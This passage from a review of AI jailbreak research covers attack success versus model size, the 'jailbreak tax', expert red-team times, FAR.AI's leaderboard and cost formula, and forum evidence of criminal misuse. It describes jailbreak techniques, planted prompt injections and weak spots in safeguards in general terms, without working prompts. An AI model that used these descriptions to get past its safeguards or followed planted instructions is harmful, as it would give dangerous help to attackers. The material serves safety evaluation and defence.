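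The results may differ partly because Panfilov and colleagues calculated the 0.83 correlation without the four early Llamas, whose unusual resistance would have weakened it. The strength of the attackers may also matter. On the capability-gap curve, attack success falls quickly only once the target is more capable than the attacker. The competition attracted skilled people, and if few of the models were more capable than they were, differences in capability between models would have had little effect.

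The tasks also differed. Many of the competition's attacks were prompt injections planted in documents or web pages. These succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks in direct chat. A model might be good at recognising harmful requests and still follow a planted instruction.

Results from experiments on model size alone are similarly mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes to classify text, gave them no safety training and then tried to fool them. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack worked almost every time on a model with 7.6 million parameters but less than 20 per cent of the time on one with 12 billion. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one less than a fiftieth of its size.

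Among chat models that already had safety training, larger ones resisted harmful requests better. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures resistance by the computing power an attacker must spend. It compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack, so a company can't assume that a bigger model will need less protection.

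### The jailbreak tax

An attacker who gets an answer may still get a bad one. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80 questions in 100 correctly, and a jailbroken copy answers 60 correctly, the tax is 25 per cent.

It is hard to measure how much jailbreaking worsens a model's answers to dangerous questions, because only experts can judge the answers and researchers rarely have a copy of the model without safeguards for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse all biology or mathematics questions, then tried to jailbreak them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded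 school mathematics problems to be about bombs and other alarming subjects, which the model's existing safety training made it refuse. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions to check whether strange wording alone caused mistakes.

The jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely among the eight kinds of attack. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94 per cent of the school problems. An automated attack that repeatedly reworded its requests reduced that accuracy by 91 per cent, to about 8 per cent. Other attacks barely reduced it. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

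An attack's success at getting answers did not predict its jailbreak tax, the loss in answer quality it caused. The tax was about as high on Llama 3.1 405B as on the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Developers could therefore hope that even a successful jailbreak would make a strong model's help much less useful.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that defenders can no longer rely on this hope. The Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside testers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

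When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each set of questions, with the jailbroken figures averaged over all the jailbreaks.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
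| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT Text) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

A stronger model is more useful to an attacker because it starts out more capable and loses less of that capability when jailbroken. On the graduate-level science questions, jailbroken Haiku answered 39 per cent correctly and jailbroken Opus 87 per cent. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 also beat Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range Claude model, running without a jailbreak on all five test sets.

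Much of the improvement comes from stronger models decoding requests more accurately. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, and weaker models often misread the encoding. This may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from size. Their most damaging attacks used another model to reword the request, and if the rewording confuses the question, a stronger target can't necessarily recover it. But they also tried telling the rewording model to leave the question unchanged, so this is at most part of the explanation. They also compared three sizes of one older model family, none of which reasons at length before it answers.

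Opus 4.6 still lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning questions when jailbroken, and Zhu and colleagues generally found larger losses on tasks that need more reasoning. In a preliminary test, they asked a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training to carry out biology research over many steps. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by an average of 40 per cent. This result may be more relevant to serious harm than the quiz scores are. But the researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to the task only roughly, and a more skilful attacker might lose less performance.

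Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers. The main exception was an automated attack, which evaded the classifier on 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. Under this attack, Opus 4.6 lost only 2 per cent of its accuracy on the harmless questions. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. They advise companies not to rely on this loss of accuracy when arguing that a model is safe to release. That seems right, since the argument would fail as soon as one attacker found a method that caused little loss.

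### What a bypass is worth

How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on what the model can do. UK AISI has tracked these capabilities in biology and computer security, in models released up to October 2025.

Specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on a set of difficult, open-ended biology questions. Models first beat them in early 2024, and the best later scored up to 60 per cent higher. On questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, experts scored 44 per cent and the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than that.

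Another UK AISI study tested directly whether models help novices, which these scores do not show. Non-experts were asked to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but UK AISI also reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

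In computer security, models completed less than 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about 50 per cent two years later. In 2025, UK AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience. The length of tasks that models could complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

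Even so, those models often failed at multi-stage attacks on a simulated network and struggled to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, from start to finish. Newer models have improved on related tasks. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Sonnet 4 answered 64 per cent of the cloning questions correctly without a jailbreak, and Opus 4.6 answered 97 per cent when it reasoned for as long as possible. UK AISI's figures for 2025 therefore probably understate what someone could get by jailbreaking a leading model today.

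### Computing power on both sides

A defender can let a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more computing power. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker inserted text designed to make it answer "42". In another, it had to find a fact on a web page that contained hostile instructions.

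Attacks on these tasks generally worked less often when the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. The researchers had not trained the models against the attacks or described the attacks to them beforehand. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas many other defences make them worse.

The results for misuse were much less encouraging. An automated attacker often found a way to word a harmful request so that it was unclear whether answering would break the rules, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Suppose a cooking assistant must not give recipes with nuts, and a user asks for coconut cake. The assistant could reason for a long time and still be unable to determine whether its maker meant the rule to cover coconuts. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but someone still has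 to write that rule.

Other studies found further limits. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer reasoning also helps smaller open models, but makes them less robust if attackers can access the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already robust, which makes it a poor substitute for safety training. In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

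A defender can also use computing power earlier, on adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks its own model and trains it to respond correctly to those attacks. Howe and colleagues compared how much computing power this training takes with how much it takes to attack the trained model. Attackers who used more computing power succeeded more often, even against models trained this way.

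They then asked how much more an attacker must spend to keep the same success rate when the defender spends more. For every model size, the attacker's spending had to grow by a smaller factor than the defender's. Suppose each hundredfold increase by the defender required only a tenfold increase by the attacker. If both increased their spending a hundredfold, attacks would succeed more often than before.

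The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but their largest models had only about 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests also involved classifying text, and one of their main attacks needed access to the model's internal workings, which users of a public service do not have. The exact balance could be quite different for a commercial chat assistant.

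The findings of Zaremba and Howe are compatible because they concern different kinds of spending. The developer pays for adversarial training before release, no matter how many people then use the model. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every request, including harmless ones, so a company with a very large number of users may be reluctant to use much of it. It could save money by reserving long reasoning for suspicious requests, but then it would need a filter that can recognise them.

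## Expert testing: how much effort a jailbreak takes

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works, but not how much effort it took to find. Many of the experiments above also tested models without the filters that commercial products add. Expert testers usually attack the complete product and measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, either in hours of skilled work or in what the search would cost.

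### Ten minutes and seven hours

In two years of testing up to late 2025, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tried to break. Its definition of "universal" covers the accuracy of the answers but, unlike FAR.AI's, has no percentage threshold.

Its best-known result compares biological misuse tests on two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one model. The other took an expert more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required inventing a new technique. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second one.

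The 10 minutes were spent using somebody else's discovery, while the seven hours were spent making one that other people might then have reused in minutes.

UKTN (2025), a British technology news outlet, reported the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but the number comes from one test on each of two models. If the models were equally hard to break and the time to find a jailbreak varied as randomly as the wait for a rare event, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about 2 per cent of such comparisons. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 40. UK AISI also chose the pair to illustrate progress in certain systems, and other recent models could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

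### Well defended in biology, less so elsewhere

The same model can be much harder to jailbreak on one subject than on another. In his December 2025 talk, Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. That 30-fold gap is nearly as large as the gap between the two unnamed models.

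UK AISI suggests two reasons. Companies build some monitors to catch only one category of request, which leaves the others less protected. A category with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend, because the company can block more requests without getting in the way of ordinary users. Computer security is difficult to defend because so much of it is dual-use. OpenAI's mid-2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports results consistent with this: on difficult test sets, the monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology cases but 80.6 per cent of those in computer security.

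Protection can be uneven even within a category, and UK AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. It also found large differences between companies. Open-weight models were about as quick to break as the worst-defended commercial ones, and according to the summary of Davies's talk, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Seven hours of resistance in biology is therefore a poor guide to how long a model would resist requests for malware, or how long a competitor's model would resist requests in any category.

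### Newer tests in computer security

In 2026, UK AISI testers spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

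The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a figure of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, apparently from the same test. It describes another session in which the red team's software sent thousands of questions to an unnamed model, which eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. Human hours measure only part of the effort in such an attack. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that reduces the human labour needed by automatically generating universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems.

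The table sets out the times from UK AISI's tests.

| Model | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes, using a public weakness |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| Unnamed, described in December 2025 | Biology | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
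| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Computer security | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Computer security | Often within hours, with inside information |

The times in the table do not form a single trend, because the models differed and so did the information available to the testers. At some companies, the time needed to get past defences against hacking requests may have risen from minutes to hours in a few months.

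### The same attacks on four companies' models

The hours a jailbreak takes also depend on who attempts it. FAR.AI removed much of that variation by running one set of attacks against models from several companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report the July results for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

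The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. Of these, 23 are ways of presenting a harmful request and 21 are additions meant to make the model more willing to answer. Another 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and six are follow-up messages written in advance. They adapted the public techniques instead of copying them, because companies often block the exact wording of a well-known attack.

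The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. A computer chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The red-teamer did not tailor them to any particular model.

The researchers then tested each combination on up to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and computer security. Half of the requests were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and the other half stated a harmful aim more plainly. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers began with eight requests per domain. A combination that worked on at least half of them went on to 24 more, and if it worked on half of those, to all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent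 of the full set.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

These counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert-guided combinations worked, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, only more effectively. On Grok and Gemini, both kinds of attack nearly always did best in the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93). A company could therefore use cheap random testing to find where it needs better defences.

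Biology was again the best-protected domain. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. Each company's automatic checks also stopped at least 80 per cent of the biology requests sent without a jailbreak before the model could answer. Google's and SpaceXAI's checks stopped none of the computer security requests.

In the full results, even the expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch announcement, contradicts this by stating that a $58 attack obtained harmful information from the model in every domain.

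In an earlier round of tests on some of the models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Expert-guided attacks had produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains. This fits UK AISI's view that safeguards improve where a company works on them, not automatically with each new model.

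### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The $58 and $278 in the table are averages: the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what this attacker would spend, using a formula with four factors:

expected cost = price per try × tries per candidate × candidates searched × duplication factor

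A candidate is one combination of techniques, and a try is one harmful request sent with it. The price of a try depends on the length of the request and answer and on what the company charges to use the model.

The number of tries per candidate depends on how carefully the attacker tests. The attacker first screens each candidate with eight tries and keeps only those that succeed at least four times. A technique with a 75 per cent success rate passes this screen 97 per cent of the time, while one with a 10 per cent success rate passes about 0.5 per cent of the time.

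The attacker then confirms each survivor on a total of 103 tries, including the first eight. This is the smallest number that can reliably separate a technique that works 85 per cent of the time from one that works 75 per cent of the time. It leaves a 5 per cent risk of accepting the weaker technique and a 20 per cent risk of rejecting the stronger one. If s is the share of candidates that pass the screen, the average is

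tries per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

The number of candidates an attacker has to search depends on how common good jailbreaks are. Timm and colleagues estimate each candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the confirmation test. They divide the number of candidates by the sum of these chances to get the average number searched for each one that passes both. If the chances for 1,000 candidates add up to 20, the attacker has to search 50 on average.

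The duplication factor corrects for jailbreaks that are variations on one idea. Suppose two successful combinations use three techniques each and share two of them. They contain four different techniques, so their overlap is two out of four, or one half. If these are the only successes and both are equally reliable, the duplication factor is 1.5. It would be 1 if they had no techniques in common and 2 if they were identical.

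Here is the whole calculation with invented numbers. A try costs $0.02, 5 per cent of candidates pass the screen, the attacker has to search 50 candidates, and the duplication factor is 2:

tries per candidate = 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75

expected cost = $0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 2 = $25.50

Without the screen, every candidate would need 103 tries and the cost would be $206, so the screen cuts this attacker's cost by nearly 90 per cent.

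The duplication factor is the least convincing part of the formula. If 20 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who tries them in random order will, on average, find the first success equally soon whether or not the 20 are similar. Similarity matters more for an attacker whose collection lacks the shared idea, or for a company that could block all 20 with one fix. For an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools, the factor probably makes the cost estimate too high.

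### Three dollar figures that are easy to confuse

For an attacker who screens candidates and stops at the first confirmed jailbreak, Timm and colleagues calculated these costs:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
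| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Computer security | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

These figures are not comparable with the averages of $58 and $278. The launch announcement gives an average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in computer security, the model's cheapest domain by that measure. In the table, computer security costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The duplication factor probably explains much of the difference, since the average counts every variation on a successful idea as a separate discovery.

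"Over $14,200" is a third kind of number, a statistical floor calculated from a search that found no universal jailbreaks. If three in every 1,000 candidates were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5 per cent of the time. Timm and colleagues can therefore be 95 per cent confident that such jailbreaks are no more common than that. At that rate, an attacker would have to search about 333 candidates on average to find one, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost $14,200.

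The floor depends on how much testing FAR.AI did as well as on the safeguards. If it had tried 2,000 random candidates and all had failed, the floor would have roughly doubled, although the models would have been no safer. The floor in biology is also the same for all four models, even though their companies charge different prices. Finding a jailbreak for Fable 5 with this kind of search could cost far more than $14,200, and there may be none to find, so having that much money doesn't guarantee getting one. Someone with a better method might spend much less.

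When FAR.AI states that costs vary "by over a hundredfold", it is therefore comparing a measured cost with a lower bound. Its ranking of the models is more reliable than the ratio. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings in the formula, the dollar amounts changed considerably, but Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All the amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and pays only for using the model. They also leave out the risk that a company will close the attacker's account. Screening 1,500 combinations on 40 requests for four models takes 240,000 harmful messages, which a company would have a good chance of noticing.

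### What the leaderboard cannot detect

The attacks, including any follow-up messages, were fixed in advance and did not change in response to the model's replies or refusals. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run on this scale, though they can be particularly effective against well-defended models. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this is not the hardest possible test. The attacks also took place in ordinary chat, without agents or tools.

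Grading was imperfect too. Automatic graders judged whether each answer was relevant, specific and harmful. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked these judgements on 600 answers and agreed with 89 per cent of them. The graders counted only 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. The true error rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers reread only the answers on which the graders and the red team disagreed. Rereading these could clear the graders of errors that people had made, but it couldn't catch answers that both had misjudged.

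If graders miss successes, they could overlook universal jailbreaks. Suppose a technique works on 90 per cent of requests and the graders miss 23.6 per cent of its successes. It will appear to work on about 69 per cent, which is below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology, the graders missed a third of successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would appear to work on 67 per cent of requests and would usually not count as universal.

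This makes the absence of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less reassuring. But the graders recognised ten of them on Grok 4.3, so they cannot miss a third of the successes with every technique. The estimate also comes from only 60 successful biology answers. There is little sign that the graders missed many successes on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In samples of 100 answers from each of their predecessors, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, people found no successful jailbreaks after the second reading.

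The harmful answers had to contain enough detail for a specialist to assess, but nobody checked whether they were correct. Timm and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable. Their evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested only Claude models, so Grok and Gemini may lose more accuracy when jailbroken.

The results also don't measure uplift. An answer had to contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist to count as a success. The researchers compiled each checklist from answers by a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attacker who got such an answer from Grok 4.5 had broken its safeguards, but might have obtained much the same information from a model that anyone can download.

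Finally, the test contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused to answer anything would have scored perfectly. Fable 5's checks stopped all the harmful requests even when they came without a jailbreak, but the leaderboard doesn't measure how many legitimate questions the checks would also have stopped.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI has proposed a standard based on this test, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. A model meets it if users cannot reliably obtain practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks through any known or easily discovered version of these attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it. Timm and colleagues think these failures were avoidable, since other companies have already deployed and publicly described defences that work. They add that the strongest safeguards they tested appear to have taken more than a year to develop.

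The standard is more informative about models that fail than about models that pass. If a model fails, an attack that takes fairly little effort works against it. The standard does not test adaptive attacks, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to them. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report so that they could repair the weaknesses, but a company could also make passing easier by blocking only the particular combinations in the report, without improving its defences against new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

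The announcement suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Its main argument for a common minimum is that an attacker who can't get help from one model will try another, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the model with the weakest safeguards. This argument is strongest when the models are about equally capable. If the poorly defended model is much less capable, the attacker gets worse help, and strong safeguards on the better model still prevent some harm.

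### Two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, but UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in computer security in every round of its tests. The original account of those tests is in OpenAI's system card for the model.

In each round of testing, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved its safeguards. The testers often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Some of these let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, with no apparent loss of ability on public tests. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

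The two results are compatible. FAR.AI's attacks could not adapt, whereas UK AISI's experts could change their approach after each failure and had information that ordinary attackers lack: the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the system that monitored the model, and immediate notice of how the classifiers had labelled each exchange. A tester with that information can work out which layer stopped an attack and why. An outsider, who sees only that the attack failed, would probably need longer, though the system card gives no estimate of how much longer.

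Timing may also have contributed. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, once it was publicly available. By then, OpenAI had acted on UK AISI's findings and on those of four private red-teaming organisations, which had begun work on 3 June. Some attacks that worked in June may therefore have failed in July.

GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. It withstood all of FAR.AI's combinations, yet UK AISI's experts broke its safeguards in six hours. A clean result on the leaderboard is therefore good evidence that a model resists common attacks, but weak evidence that it would resist a skilled team.

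OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks gives some idea of how much more effort a determined tester can apply. Its automated attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of chip for running AI models. At a made-up price of $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, or about 50 times FAR.AI's floor. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, when OpenAI used the best jailbreak it found. That is almost the same as the 83.6 per cent it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 per cent of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. But that last result covers only one attack, while UK AISI was considering the whole system when it said it expected further jailbreaks.

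OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra is harder to break than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the fixed prompts described in OpenAI's system card exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI's attacking models had written them to defeat GPT models and the company expected the older ones to do badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. The tests left out the classifiers that protect the public product, so they measure only the model's own resistance. The results cannot be converted into the number of hours an expert team would need to break the complete system.

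## Records of public use: who probes models and what becomes of their findings

Teams like UK AISI's consist of a few specialists, whereas Anthropic has referred to a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 users of a service with 300 million users tried to get past its safeguards, that would be 30,000 people, about 15 times as many as took part in Gray Swan AI and UK AISI's 2025 competition.

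What people do with a working jailbreak matters as much as how many people are looking for one. If they report it, the developer can fix the flaw. If they post it online, anyone can use it until the flaw is fixed. If they keep it to themselves, the developer may never learn of it.

### Who looks for jailbreaks

Many people who look for jailbreaks are hobbyists who enjoy the challenge. Others are researchers hoping for a bounty, which companies pay for reported weaknesses. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI write in AI Frontiers that many jailbreakers publish their findings on X instead of signing the secrecy agreements that bounty programmes require.

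Criminals and extremists also share what they learn, but among themselves. Two employees of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told the German broadcaster DW that extremists have Telegram channels devoted to AI. Members exchange prompts, plan how to get the answers they want from chatbots and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. State groups have the most reason to stay silent, since a published technique would soon stop working.

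The organisers of the 2025 competition counted failures as well as successes, which is unusual among records of public probing. Participants made an average of roughly 900 attempts each, and about 3.4 per cent of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, ten more people of similar skill and persistence would have added about 300 successes. Those people would probably have found far fewer new weaknesses, because several people can find the same one. More participants therefore help a developer most when they bring different ideas, or when a weakness is so rare that only a very large number of attempts would reveal it.

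Competition entrants also have permission to attack, so they can try hundreds of times without risking a ban, as ordinary users would. A competition's success rate can't be applied directly to a public service, where nobody outside the company knows how many attempts failed.

### What Pliny the Liberator showed

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny credited prompting methods that involved several AI agents. They posted screenshots of answers about computer security, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what they said was Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

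Screenshots can show that a chatbot answered a question, but they don't let an outsider repeat the attack, find out how many tries it took or confirm which model wrote the answer.

Anthropic, the only developer involved, denied that this was a jailbreak. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which Anthropic described as a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The company said that its strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so overcoming a refusal does not turn them off.

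Blocked requests fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, which could explain how another model's answers got into the screenshots. SecurityWeek does not report which model Anthropic thought had produced them.

The two sides also seem to have meant different things by a jailbreak. If Pliny got Fable 5 to answer requests it was trained to refuse, one layer of its safeguards failed. Anthropic counts an attack as a jailbreak only if it gets past the model's core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Both accounts could be accurate if the model stopped refusing but its answers were harmless.

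Anthropic added that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting round the safeguards to produce dangerous content. This is some evidence in the company's favour, because it can read conversations that outsiders can't. But a jailbreak disguised well enough to get past the classifiers might also escape a later review, especially if the reviewers rely on similar tools.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, stated as fact that people had got round the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days, with more confidence than the evidence allowed. SecurityWeek's account contains no independent test to support either Pliny or Anthropic. On this evidence, Pliny probably overcame some refusals, but nobody has shown that they obtained dangerous help from Fable 5.

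### What criminals say to each other

Cybercrime forums show ordinary misuse better than a single disputed claim does. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre holds more than 100 million posts from such forums and chat channels. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched these posts for discussions of AI from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. They found 97,895 threads, read about 3,200 closely and later added a smaller sample that runs to July 2026.

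Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of their safeguards and given extra training in crime. Forum members were very interested, but mostly in getting free access. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products helped beginners write working tools or learn to hack. The apparent developers of one widely reported product admitted in 2024 that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known jailbreak.

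Members also tried to jailbreak mainstream models. They had some early success, but from late 2024 they complained that methods were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many then turned to open-weight models, on which a jailbreak keeps working, but these models were slower and generally much less useful. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaks for mainstream models became increasingly elaborate. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to AI companies' fairly successful efforts to stop them.

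Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are making large-scale misuse by beginners harder, a finding they call possibly counter-intuitive for a critical paper. A jailbreak that works for only a few days also stops working well within the month that the simulated developer in Clymer and colleagues' work had to repair a universal jailbreak. However, the company can also find techniques that many people share on a forum, and private ones may last much longer.

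Most of the useful help that forum members described required no jailbreak. Experienced programmers asked for ordinary code, such as a script to download and sort emails, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. When they used a model for crime, it mainly saved them time on routine programming. Safeguards that judge each request by its content can do little to prevent such use, because the code for a fraudulent shop's website may be the same as an honest shop's. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone on the forums using a model to discover a new software flaw.

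Fake sexual images of real people show more clearly what a safeguard can achieve. In 2023, one forum seller offered to make such images with AI for $1 each, or $40 for 50. People would have had little reason to pay if every image generator had made the pictures on request. In early 2026, users of Grok's image generator could easily make them without specialist skills, and the abuse led to calls to ban X, the platform that included the generator. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of such services over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work.

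### What the forums leave out

The forums represent small-time criminals better than organised gangs or governments, which Hughes and colleagues did not set out to study. People who have found something profitable may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that the forums reward those who show off a working method, and that sellers would advertise any real success. That is persuasive for people who sell tools or want a reputation, but less so for someone who makes money from a private jailbreak and would lose that income if others joined in.

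Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a case in which Russian cybercriminals used jailbreaks for hacking. A few capable groups could therefore be getting serious help while most forum members get little.

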